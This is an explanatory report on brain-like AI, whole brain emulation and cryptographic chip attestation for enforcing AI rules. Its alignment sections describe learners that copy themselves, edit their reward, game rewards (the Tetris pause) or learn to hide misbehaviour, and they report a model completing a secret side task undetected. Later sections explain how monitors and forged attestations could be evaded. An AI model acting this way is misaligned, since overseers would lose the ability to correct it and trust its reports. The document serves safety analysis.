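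Finally, a learner needs experience to learn from. Fitting twenty years of it into 100 days means experiencing the world 73 times faster than a person does. Developers can play video or run a simulation at that speed, but a robot can't pick up cups 73 times faster. Developers would need many robots learning in parallel, or a simulation good enough to replace the robots.

### Objections and the evidence of 2026

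Companies have spent enormous sums on AI, so it is fair to ask why none of them has found such a powerful method. Byrnes conceded that sudden, very profitable breakthroughs are rare, but he gave a few examples of ideas that people could have had much earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had proved it despite a million-dollar prize, yet the proof might still turn out to be elegant in hindsight.

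On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that was found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that two independently written checkers accepted it the next day.

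The proof supports one of Byrnes's points, that a famous problem can resist everyone for a long time and then be solved with little warning. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of this problem might come in 2050. By 25 November a group at Anthropic, working with Claude, had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length. This also fits Byrnes's picture, because the first working version of a brain-like algorithm might likewise be streamlined quickly.

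But the proof looks more like a huge combination of existing mathematics than the discovery of a simple core. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who describes the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. A simpler proof may follow. The analogy also isn't evidence about the cortex itself.

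Another objection is that AI systems will discover the brain's method themselves, and the proof does more to weaken Byrnes's reply to this one. He predicted that language models would remain research tools comparable to a search engine. Alpöge guided the work for months, but a search engine could not have made Claude's contribution. Byrnes also replies that it hardly matters who makes the discovery, because the dangerous period comes afterwards. That reply still holds. If AI can speed up the research, the discovery may come sooner than the 5 to 25 years he estimated.

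Neuroscience is in some ways harder for AI to research than number theory, because much of the evidence comes from slow experiments on living tissue and a proof checker cannot confirm a theory of the cortex. But engineers can test a learning algorithm by running it, and the less compute it needs, the more versions they can try.

Language models might also reach superintelligence first, which would make a later discovery about the brain less important. Byrnes's case against them depends on a distinction between knowing how to do a task and figuring out an unfamiliar one. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests something close to the second ability by putting an agent in a new environment without instructions, so that it has to infer the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its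 reasoning between requests. These results weaken Byrnes's claim considerably but don't refute it, since a benchmark environment is far simpler than a business and no model is known to have built a billion-dollar company unaided. Byrnes still held in December, in *My AGI safety research* (2026), that the brain's algorithm is more powerful than language models.

Even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm, it may not arrive all at once. In the first comment under his post, a critic argues that developers would first run an inefficient version on a large cluster, perhaps combined with a language model, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. If that early version needed a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime, the central estimate of training compute would rise to 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A 100-day run would then need about 180,000 H100s and 260 megawatts,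 which would be hard for regulators to miss.

The critic also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. Programs took years to pass through the human range in chess and go, and going from a skilled to a strongly superhuman go player took perhaps 30 to 300 times more compute. Byrnes replies that something specific would have to slow progress down, and he can't see what. The critic answers that the ordinary work of making an algorithm efficient would slow it down. Language models are the closest precedent, and they support the critic's view, since they needed years of this work even though a 30-page guide could explain their basic design. How long the work would take now is less clear, because AI systems can do a growing share of it.

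### Alignment without imitation

Language models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, by imitating what people wrote, so they pick up human habits too. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) illustrates this with invented numbers for a hard mathematical proof. The model's chance of writing it correctly might be 10^−50 before training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after all the later training. Pretraining then supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, or doublings of that chance. The later training starts from a model that is already recognisably human, but this doesn't show which stage determines the model's goals, since a few bits could affect them a great deal.

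A brain-like system would start without any of this. Byrnes expects it to use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and adjusts its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward. One part of the system, the critic, estimates the future reward V(s) that it can expect from a situation s. After each step it computes an error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. If δ is positive, the critic raises V(s). The system chooses its plans by consulting the critic, and the true reward corrects the critic only afterwards. That is too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward.

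Post-training would become much harder. With a language model, it only has to favour some existing behaviours over others, and developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. A brain-like system would have to learn all its behaviour from the reward, so any mistake in the reward would matter more. Such mistakes can have unintended results, as when a program learned to pause Tetris indefinitely so that it could not lose. Human ratings don't solve the problem, because people can only penalise what they notice, and the system may learn not to get caught. A written constitution wouldn't help early in training, because the system couldn't yet read.

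Overseers would also lose much of the reasoning they now read. Language models reason in words because they learned from words, and Claude Mythos 5.1 completed its secret side task undetected less often when it reasoned at length first. A brain-like system might learn to speak but could still form its plans in activations, much as people often form plans before they have words for them. Interpretability researchers could still copy those activations from a digital chip. But natural language autoencoders start from copies of a model that already writes English, so researchers would need another way to connect an unfamiliar network to language.

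Using a weaker, trusted AI to check a stronger one would also be less reliable, because the stronger one would keep learning. Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months planning a new company. A supervisor that samples one decision in a thousand would lack what the AI learned in that time, and would have to redo much of the project to judge even that one decision. If the supervisor learned the same things, its own motives might change.

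How much of this would happen depends on how much the system learns by imitating human text. Byrnes assumes it does none of this. Developers would have a strong commercial reason to add some, since it would make an early version useful sooner, and the system might then keep some human habits and readable reasoning.

### Where social motives come from

Understanding the brain could also help with alignment, because the brain is a working example of a learner that often cares about others. Byrnes attributes this to the brain's reward function, which lies mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem and also makes food pleasant and injury painful. He guesses that the part responsible for compassion and for following social norms is equivalent to dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Developers who knew how that part works could give an AI similar motives from the start.

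He thinks the reward would have to respond to what the system is thinking as well as what it does, so that the system would no longer benefit from hiding bad behaviour. This requires a way to recognise which activity in a network represents another person's pain, when the network has formed its own concepts. Nobody knows how the brainstem does this. Human drives also include spite and a desire for status, and people with great power over others have often treated them badly. A faithful copy of human drives would therefore not be safe enough for a superintelligence, and developers would have to understand the drives well enough to change them.

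Researchers may well work out how the cortex learns before they understand these drives. Developers would then have a powerful learner and, as Byrnes puts it, an empty space in the source code where the reward function should go. He thinks governments have almost no chance of stopping researchers from publishing small experiments with new learning algorithms. Funders have more influence over which discovery comes first. Those who accept even part of his argument have good reason to fund work on social drives now and to be more cautious about funding work on how the cortex learns.

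## Whole brain emulation

Developers who wanted an AI with human motives could also copy a whole brain, drives included, without working out how the drives function. A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a research programme for developing it in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). They distinguished a simulation, which can match the original's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail.

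*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) compares an emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The language model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or admit to having none. The report reserves the term "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

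### Recording, mapping and running a brain

An emulation project has three steps:

1. Record activity in a living brain. Researchers insert electrodes, or make neurons glow when they fire and film them through a microscope.
2. Map the structure. After death, technicians preserve the brain and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. Electron microscopes image the slices, software traces each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct the mistakes. The result is a connectome, and the work of making it is called connectomics.
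3. Run a model. Programmers give every neuron an equation, connect the equations according to the map, and adjust the unknown numbers until the model's activity matches the recordings.

The map alone does not give behaviour. Biologists published the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of the worm. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but leaves out how strong they are, how long a signal takes to cross them, and how each neuron responds electrically. A fruit-fly model that a Berkeley group published in 2024 fills these gaps in the simplest possible way. The input to neuron i is roughly

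I_i = g Σ_j A_ij s_j,

where A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i (negative if they inhibit it), s_j is 1 when neuron j fires and 0 otherwise, and g is one constant for the entire brain, which the researchers set by trial and error. Ten synapses always count for twice as much as five, and every neuron has the same threshold.

This crude model worked surprisingly well. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from feeding flies reasonably closely. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a simulated fly optic lobe that accurately predicted which neurons respond to which images, and quotes the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, who sees such results as the start of a new field. Mineault suggests that this approach may work less well for mammals, because fly brains are much alike and their wiring largely determines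 what they do, whereas much of the mammalian cortex depends on learning.

Even in the worm, the wiring only partly predicts how neurons affect one another. In one experiment, researchers used light to activate neurons in the head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the connectome predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

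### From the worm to the human brain

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Recording of single neurons | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About ten maps | About half of them, for minutes | Crawling towards food |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Imaged, with corrections under way | 70,000 or more, about once a second | Eye control, holding position in a current |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands | Feeding and grooming |
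| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, partly corrected | About 1 million | Parts of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 104 neurons corrected | Tiny areas, in patients | All neurons, with guessed wiring |

The most detailed worm model, BAAIWorm, includes 136 neurons with 14 types of ion channel and moves a simulated body in a realistic zigzag. It covers 45% of the worm's neurons, half of what the 2025 report requires of a whole-brain model. Another approach trains neural networks to predict a worm's brain activity from past activity, without modeling the biology. With recordings from 284 worms, the predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Zanichelli and colleagues relay an estimate that reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

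The largest human model is much cruder. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons, the 2025 report's project lead, describes how researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of real speed. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's head and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, perhaps a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation showed that a computer can handle that many simplified neurons, but it showed little about how a human brain works.

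Brain mapping is quickly getting cheaper. Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm project and costs about $100 in recent work on small animals. Mouse neurons are bigger and more branched, and correcting the software's tracing still costs about $1,000 per neuron. To map a whole brain for $1 billion, the full cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. Schons thinks automatic correction will achieve much of this reduction, and cites PATHFINDER, a Google tracing system that cuts the human work by a factor of about 80.

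Recording neural activity is much harder to scale. The best optical methods measure a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Measuring every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would require 17.2 trillion, about 860,000 times as many, and light does not penetrate far enough into living tissue to collect them. Researchers would have to infer the activity of most neurons from their shape, wiring and chemistry. They hope to learn how to do this by studying small animals, in which they can measure both structure and activity, but nobody has shown that the method would work in mammals.

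### The fly emulations of 2026

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. In an announcement quoted by Futurism, co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross presented the fly as the first whole-brain emulation to run the full cycle from sensing to acting.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. The team connected the Berkeley brain model to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes simulated tastes and touches to the brain model, reads the activity of a few output neurons, and uses it to steer the body. The team chose these neurons from the more than 1,000 that carry commands from a real fly's brain to its body, and set by hand how strongly each affects speed or turning. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then move the legs. The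 simulated fly's vision hardly affects what it does, and learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

The model has about 140,000 neurons, enough to pass the 90% test for a whole brain. Activity between the taste neurons and the output neurons follows the fly's own wiring, so that part is a rough emulation at the level of very simple neurons. The leg movements are simulation in the 2025 report's sense, because the controllers reproduce the fly's walk but not the mechanism behind it. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the Berkeley model and helped write the 2025 report, is also on the Eon team. The team says the result does not prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full behaviour.

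*The digital sphinx* tests how much such demonstrations prove by attaching a model of a worm's nervous system to a fly's body. Layers between the two were trained with reinforcement learning to produce a fly's walking movements. A worm has no legs, so any walking must come mainly from the trained layers. Convincing movement is therefore weak evidence that a brain model is right. A better test would be to silence a particular neuron in both the model and the animal and compare the effects.

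The maps also improved a great deal during the year. A fly map published in June traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*). In September, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male fly's complete nervous system, with 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It includes the nerve cord, which carries the brain's commands to the muscles, so modellers can now replace some of Eon's hand-made links with real wiring. Hobbyists quickly posted videos of the male fly's brain playing video games. Mineault examined those with available code and found that most lacked a working loop from sensation to movement, and that one had memorised a single level.

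Januszewski and Jain also describe an early dataset that combines neural activity and wiring from the same zebrafish larva. Modellers most need this kind of data because it lets them check whether a model built from the wiring predicts that fish's neural activity.

### Learning over hours and days

Synaptic change is the least understood process in the brain. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and biologists have good equations for that response. Over minutes and hours, synapses strengthen or weaken, and over days and weeks, some disappear and new ones grow. These slow changes depend on gene activity and protein production inside each cell, and nobody has rules that predict them under ordinary conditions.

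An emulation without learning rules would have fixed connections between its neurons. It might hold a short conversation, but it could not form lasting memories or learn a job. If the rules were slightly wrong, the emulation might start out like the original person and gradually change. Sedatives can block memory formation and antidepressants can alter emotional reactions, both through small changes in brain chemistry. An emulation with faulty learning rules might resemble someone who had been taking an unknown drug for months.

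The rules are hard to find because the microscopes that show synapses in enough detail need dead tissue, so researchers can't image the same synapse twice. They can instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways, and preserve them at different times. A million such measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what researchers need. Neurons in a dish may also learn differently from neurons in a brain. Januszewski and Jain report some progress in an electric fish, where researchers combined a wiring map with other data to build a detailed model of learning in one circuit. Emulating a human would require a similarly detailed model of learning for the whole brain.

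These slow learning rules are the weakest part, followed by inferring the activity of neurons that nobody can record. Mapping is much further along, since its remaining problems are mostly cost and scale.

### What a human emulation would take

A human brain fills about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Imaging a mouse brain with electron microscopy would take 20 microscopes about five years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it would take 240,000 microscope-years. Expansion microscopy is a cheaper alternative in which a gel swells the tissue until its synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. The most detailed version images a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, which comes to about 900,000 microscope-years for a human brain. Microscopes with optics 56 times as fast exist, but not at the necessary resolution. If engineers could reach that speed at the necessary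 resolution, the scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years, and finishing it in one year would require about $3 billion worth of microscopes.

Running the emulation is mainly a problem of memory. A human brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses. If each needs 20 bytes to store its strength, its connections and its recent history, and an H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, the number of chips is

(1.7 × 10^14 × 20) / (8 × 10^10) ≈ 42,500.

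Leaving out the weakest synapses might reduce this to between 10,000 and 20,000 chips, so a reasonable range for one person thinking at normal speed is 10,000 to 40,000. Schons also estimates about 20,000, using the simplest neurons and assuming much better hardware than the Fudan team had.

Adding chips would not make the emulation think much faster. The program has to update every neuron about 10,000 times per second of brain time, and all the chips must finish one update before any starts the next. With 20,000 chips, the arithmetic for each update takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, the program has 20 microseconds per update, which leaves about 9 for the chips to communicate. At ten times human speed, it has only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic alone.

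Schons optimistically estimates that researchers could build a convincing fly or fish model in three to eight years, a mouse model in the 2030s, and a human model by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars. He says the human date could be 20 to 50 years too early. If AI systems that outperform human researchers come first, they could shorten the work considerably, but cells would still take one to three months to mature in a dish and tissue would still need weeks of chemical treatment. Researchers would want to scan and test at least one whole mouse before killing a person for a scan. These steps might take six months if everything worked the first time. A year or more is more likely, because an error discovered in the mouse would require researchers to repeat the dish experiments.

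### Overseers who can be copied

A whole brain emulation would run on digital chips, so safety testers could freeze it, copy it and read every value inside it, which they can't do with living neurons. Post-training would be much less useful, because the emulation's goals would come from a human life instead of a reward that developers chose. The emulation would also fall below compute thresholds, because its abilities would come from a scan and the only training that legally counts might be the calculations used to fit the model. Inspectors could still notice the hardware, since 20,000 H100s and their cooling use about 28 megawatts.

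The most attractive use of whole brain emulation in AI safety is oversight. A laboratory could scan somebody with excellent judgement and have a thousand copies check the work of AI systems. Each copy could start every morning from the same saved state, so its standards would not drift over the years as people's opinions do.

Copies also make the same mistakes. If one reviewer's judgement has an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation ρ, the average of n reviewers has variance

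σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If reviewers' errors are independent, the correlation ρ between them is 0, and using a hundred reviewers instead of one cuts the variance of their average judgment by a factor of 100. If ρ is 0.8, which is plausible for copies of one person, a hundred reviewers cut it by only about a fifth. An AI system that found an argument that fooled one copy could use it on all of them. A laboratory would do better to scan many different people, but each scan costs billions of dollars and kills the person scanned.

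Cost is a bigger obstacle. At $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. Even at five times human speed, an hour of the emulation's thinking would cost $8,000, compared with perhaps $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. A laboratory could hire 40 such professionals for the same money, and they would not all share one person's blind spots.

It would also be hard to know whether the copy was still the person the laboratory trusted. Scanning destroys the brain, so there would be no original to compare it with. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains and to produce a generic human first, with no particular person's memories or character. That might be useful for medicine, but an overseer is valuable because others have reason to trust their judgement.

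### Tests on a person

Safety tests that are routine for a language model could be cruel to an emulation. Testers repeat some of these tests thousands of times, and others put the model in invented dilemmas. Doing this to an emulated person might mean frightening and deceiving someone thousands of times, and deleting the copies afterward might amount to killing them. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) calls the mistreatment of minds inside a computer "mind crime". Volunteers could agree to the tests before being scanned, but a copy might later refuse, and testers would have to decide whether to honor the refusal.

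It would also be legally unclear whether an emulation is an AI system or a person. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, and an emulation would probably fit that definition. The Act also requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. If a copied reviewer is an AI system, it can't satisfy that requirement and needs human oversight itself. If it is a person, its employer can't own it, edit it or switch it off, and a regulator who ordered a shutdown might be ordering a death. Lawmakers would need to settle this before anyone relied on emulations as overseers, and companies would have a financial interest in the answer that gave them more control.

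### Whether to pursue it

Supporters see emulation as a safer route to advanced AI because the system would start with human values. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered three possible advantages over other routes: people would understand an emulation's abilities better, it would inherit human motives, and the transition to more powerful systems might be slower. He was cautious about all three. Emulations could later build a different kind of AI, so humanity would still face the original danger. Work on emulation might also first produce brain-inspired AI that has some of the brain's abilities but lacks human values.

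Some AI safety writers now argue that this last problem makes emulation research harmful on balance. Some parts and processes of the brain are much easier to copy than others, so researchers will have partial emulations for years before they can emulate a whole person. A developer can train the missing parts to perform well, as Eon did with its fly's legs, but this makes the system more capable without making it more human. The result could be a powerful learner with inhuman goals, and AI companies are much better placed to exploit it than the emulation project is to finish its work. On this view, the research is beneficial only if it succeeds completely. It would also be hard to keep secret because it needs thousands of people and many suppliers.

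The best reply is that neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. Suppose it accounts for 3% of AI progress, and an extra $100 million for emulation would equal 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience spending. The money would then speed up AI by 0.03 × 0.07 = 0.21% of a year, or less than a day. But this estimate relies on an average over decades in which nobody understood how the brain learns. Critics of emulation worry about what would happen if somebody did, and past averages provide little evidence about that.

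The benefits also look small by the same kind of estimate. Emulation would probably arrive after very capable AI, so it could affect the outcome only if governments paused other AI development while researchers finished it. Suppose the work takes T months during such a pause, the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and earlier funding saves Δ months. The chance that the saved time lets researchers finish before a collapse that would otherwise have stopped them is about hΔe^(−hT), which is largest when h = 1/T. With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, it is at most 0.9%, even if a pause is certain to begin. A much larger programme might save more time, but spending $100 million now would not improve safety much.

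Schons began this work hoping that emulation would make AI safer, but says he is now less certain because AI is advancing so quickly. He still supports it for medicine and basic science, and those are better reasons for funding it. The steps toward emulation also carry different risks. A connectome shows little about how synapses change, and Byrnes has defended connectomics on safety grounds because maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem could help explain human social drives. The brain's learning rules are more dangerous to publish because an AI company could use them without scanning a brain. They are also the biggest gap in emulation research, so a project that stopped before finding them would be safer but could not produce a working emulation of a person.

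## Broken encryption and the enforcement of AI rules

Regulators who can't visit a data centre must rely on what its machines report about themselves. They could require every AI chip to report its identity, its software and how much training it has done, but an operator could fake those reports unless each carried a digital signature. Most schemes for enforcing AI rules at a distance therefore need signatures that nobody can forge. In 2026, quantum-computing research and AI systems both gave regulators reasons to doubt how long today's signatures will remain secure.

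### How a signature works

A digital signature depends on a pair of linked numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the owner's computer reduces it to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. If somebody changes one letter of the message, the hash changes and the check fails.

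RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, works the same way with small numbers as with large ones. Suppose the public key is the pair 55 and 3, the private key is 27, and the hash is 9. The signer raises 9 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 4. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 4 to get 64, dividing by 55 and confirming that the remainder is 9, the same as the hash. A forger could work out the private key by factoring 55 into 5 × 11. Real keys are much harder to break because they use the product of two enormous prime numbers. In RSA-2048 the product has about 617 digits, and nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to factor it in a practical amount of time. Elliptic-curve signatures rely on a different math problem and can use much shorter keys, usually 256 or 384 bits.

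Encryption uses the same puzzles. Two computers use public keys to agree on a temporary secret key, then both use that key to encrypt and decrypt the data with a symmetric cipher such as AES.

### From the factory to the inspector

Attestation, a chip's signed statement of what it is and what software it runs, takes five steps:

1. The factory burns a private key into tiny fuses on the chip. The manufacturer puts the matching public key in a certificate and signs the certificate with its own private key, the root key.
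2. When the chip starts, permanent code checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware, the basic software that controls the chip. The chip then records a hash of the firmware and of the programs that load after it.
3. The inspector, who may be on another continent, sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs a message containing the random number and the recorded hashes.
5. The inspector's software checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate and the chip's signature on the message. It then compares the hashes with a list of approved software. The random number shows that the reply is not a recording of an old one.

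Nvidia has built attestation keys into its data-centre chips since the H100, mainly so that cloud customers can check the machines they rent. A regulator could use the same mechanism to confirm that a registered chip runs software that counts training operations. Attestation can't reveal unregistered chips, so the regulator would still need sales records.

Several other measures depend on the same kinds of keys:

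| Measure | What the keys do | If somebody can forge signatures | If somebody can decrypt stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Identify the chip and its software | An altered or unregistered chip passes as an approved one | Little changes |
| Firmware updates | Let the chip reject software its manufacturer didn't sign | The operator installs software that removes the limits | Little changes |
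| Chip licensing (a proposal) | Let the chip run at full speed only with a current licence | The operator issues its own licences | Little changes |
| Protection of stolen weights | Unlock a model only on approved chips | A thief's machine poses as an approved chip | A thief who recorded an encrypted transfer can read the weights |
| Treaty verification | Sign and encrypt the records of monitoring devices | A country submits invented records | Outsiders learn secret details of data centres |

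An attacker would gain far more from the manufacturer's root key than from the key in any one chip. If each key took five minutes to work out, the attacker would need about nine and a half years to get the keys of a million chips, but only five minutes to get the root key. The attacker could then issue certificates for any number of imaginary chips or, if the same key signs firmware, sign an update that every real chip would accept.

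An inspector who verified a report in 2027 will still know it was genuine if the cryptography protecting it is broken in 2035. But the report will no longer be evidence for anyone else, because a forger could by then produce one with a 2027 date. Treaty partners who might argue over old records would need to deposit copies with a third party when they create the records.

A spy can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already doing this. The delay makes stolen weights less valuable, since a model that leads the field in 2026 will probably be ordinary by 2032, but the layout of a military data centre could stay sensitive for much longer.

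### Fewer qubits than expected

A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve encryption. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let them quickly solve the math problems both systems rely on. Real qubits make frequent errors, so engineers would have to combine hundreds of physical qubits into each reliable "logical" qubit.

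Researchers have repeatedly lowered their estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break RSA encryption. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, although the calculation would take up to a week. He assumed similar hardware, so the reduction came from better algorithms and error correction.

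Breaking elliptic-curve cryptography would take an even smaller quantum computer. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes Google's estimate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit key in a few minutes, about a twentieth of the previous requirement. One version of the calculation uses fewer than 1,200 logical qubits, each made from roughly 400 physical qubits. Google withheld the details of its method and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others confirm that the method works without seeing it.

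Existing quantum computers are much smaller. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 physical qubits, and IBM's Condor, from 2023, has 1,121. A machine with 500,000 qubits would have about 450 times as many as Condor, and they would also have to be accurate enough to work together for the whole calculation. However, the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 halved about every 17 months between 2019 and 2025. It can't keep falling at that rate forever, but anyone who considers only the growth of the machines will probably predict too late a date for breaking RSA-2048.

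### Attacks found by AI systems

A mathematical shortcut could let ordinary computers break encryption without new hardware. AI systems have begun to find such shortcuts, but the published ones don't threaten any attestation key in use.

In July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview weakened the proposed signature scheme HAWK and a shortened version of AES. HAWK-256, the version that became practical to break, was only a practice target for researchers (The Hacker News, 2026). The designers intended people to use HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, whose larger keys remain impractical to attack. The AES attack would require the victim to encrypt about 2^105 inputs chosen by the attacker. At a billion inputs a second, that would take about 90,000 times the age of the universe.

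The low cost of the research is more worrying than the attacks. Anthropic spent roughly $100,000 on each attack, and the person supervising the HAWK work was not an expert in lattices, the mathematical grids on which HAWK is based. The model took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A regulator might have to decide whether to stop trusting a key before anyone had finished checking the attack on it. Cryptographers had unpleasant surprises before AI too, such as when SIKE, an earlier candidate for the US post-quantum standards, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

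The lattice attack that Anthropic published on 30 November concerns ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the American standards for quantum-resistant key exchange and signatures. Several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers, saw it two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a quantum attack whose running time grows surprisingly slowly as the lattices get bigger. Suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/8) operations on a lattice of size n. Doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 raises the number of operations from 2^128 to 2^256. For an attack that takes n^(log₂ n) operations, the same change raises the number only from 2^100 to 2^121, so a bigger lattice adds much less security.

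These figures are invented. For the real attack, CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. Stronger versions use more blocks of the same size, and the attack works less well against added blocks than against bigger ones. CIRG expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever matter in practice. Knodel (2026) similarly writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening the mathematical assumption behind a scheme doesn't necessarily break the scheme.

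Anthropic's findings still affect which signature scheme AI chips should use. They strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which lack the regular patterns that the attack exploits. ML-DSA, an obvious choice for signing attestations, uses structured lattices. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in the long-term security of the mathematics behind the two standards.

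### The unpublished discoveries

The NSA issued its warning on 2 December after AI companies made private disclosures about some cryptography in use. The NSA and two other US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

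Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are keeping their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that the laboratories haven't broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

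Outsiders can't judge how serious a weakness is without knowing how much it speeds up an attack. The best published attack on a 256-bit elliptic-curve key takes about 2^128 steps. If a discovery made that attack a million times faster, it would still take about 2^108 steps, or ten million years on a machine doing 10^18 steps a second. If the attack became a trillion trillion times faster, a much smaller machine could finish it in an afternoon.

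In its guidance, the NSA tells operators of classified and military networks to remove several cryptographic methods, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use widely. But Matishak and Martin point out that none of these methods is approved for US national security systems, and that the agency doesn't say anyone has weakened them. The NSA also suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for equipment that can't yet change, so it presumably doesn't expect keys of that size to fail soon.

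Anthropic and OpenAI, which made these discoveries, would be among the first companies that a chip-verification scheme had to check. A developer that found such a weakness could in principle forge its reports before the regulator knew that forgery was possible. Anthropic and OpenAI say they promptly told the government about their discoveries, but a future developer might not.

Anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, carried by The Jerusalem Post). Anthropic reportedly stopped in October and Google in November. VandeHei, also relying on private conversations, says it is unclear whether all three companies paused. The NSA is considering further restrictions, including security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first.

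Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, estimates that a pause gains between a few months and two years, because other developers will eventually build models that can do the same work. Until then, nobody can steal a method that the laboratories haven't found, but defenders also don't learn which schemes are about to fail. CIRG had asked the laboratories to publish more, including which systems resisted attack and how hard the laboratories had tried to break them. That information would help anyone choosing a signature scheme for a chip that has to last for years.

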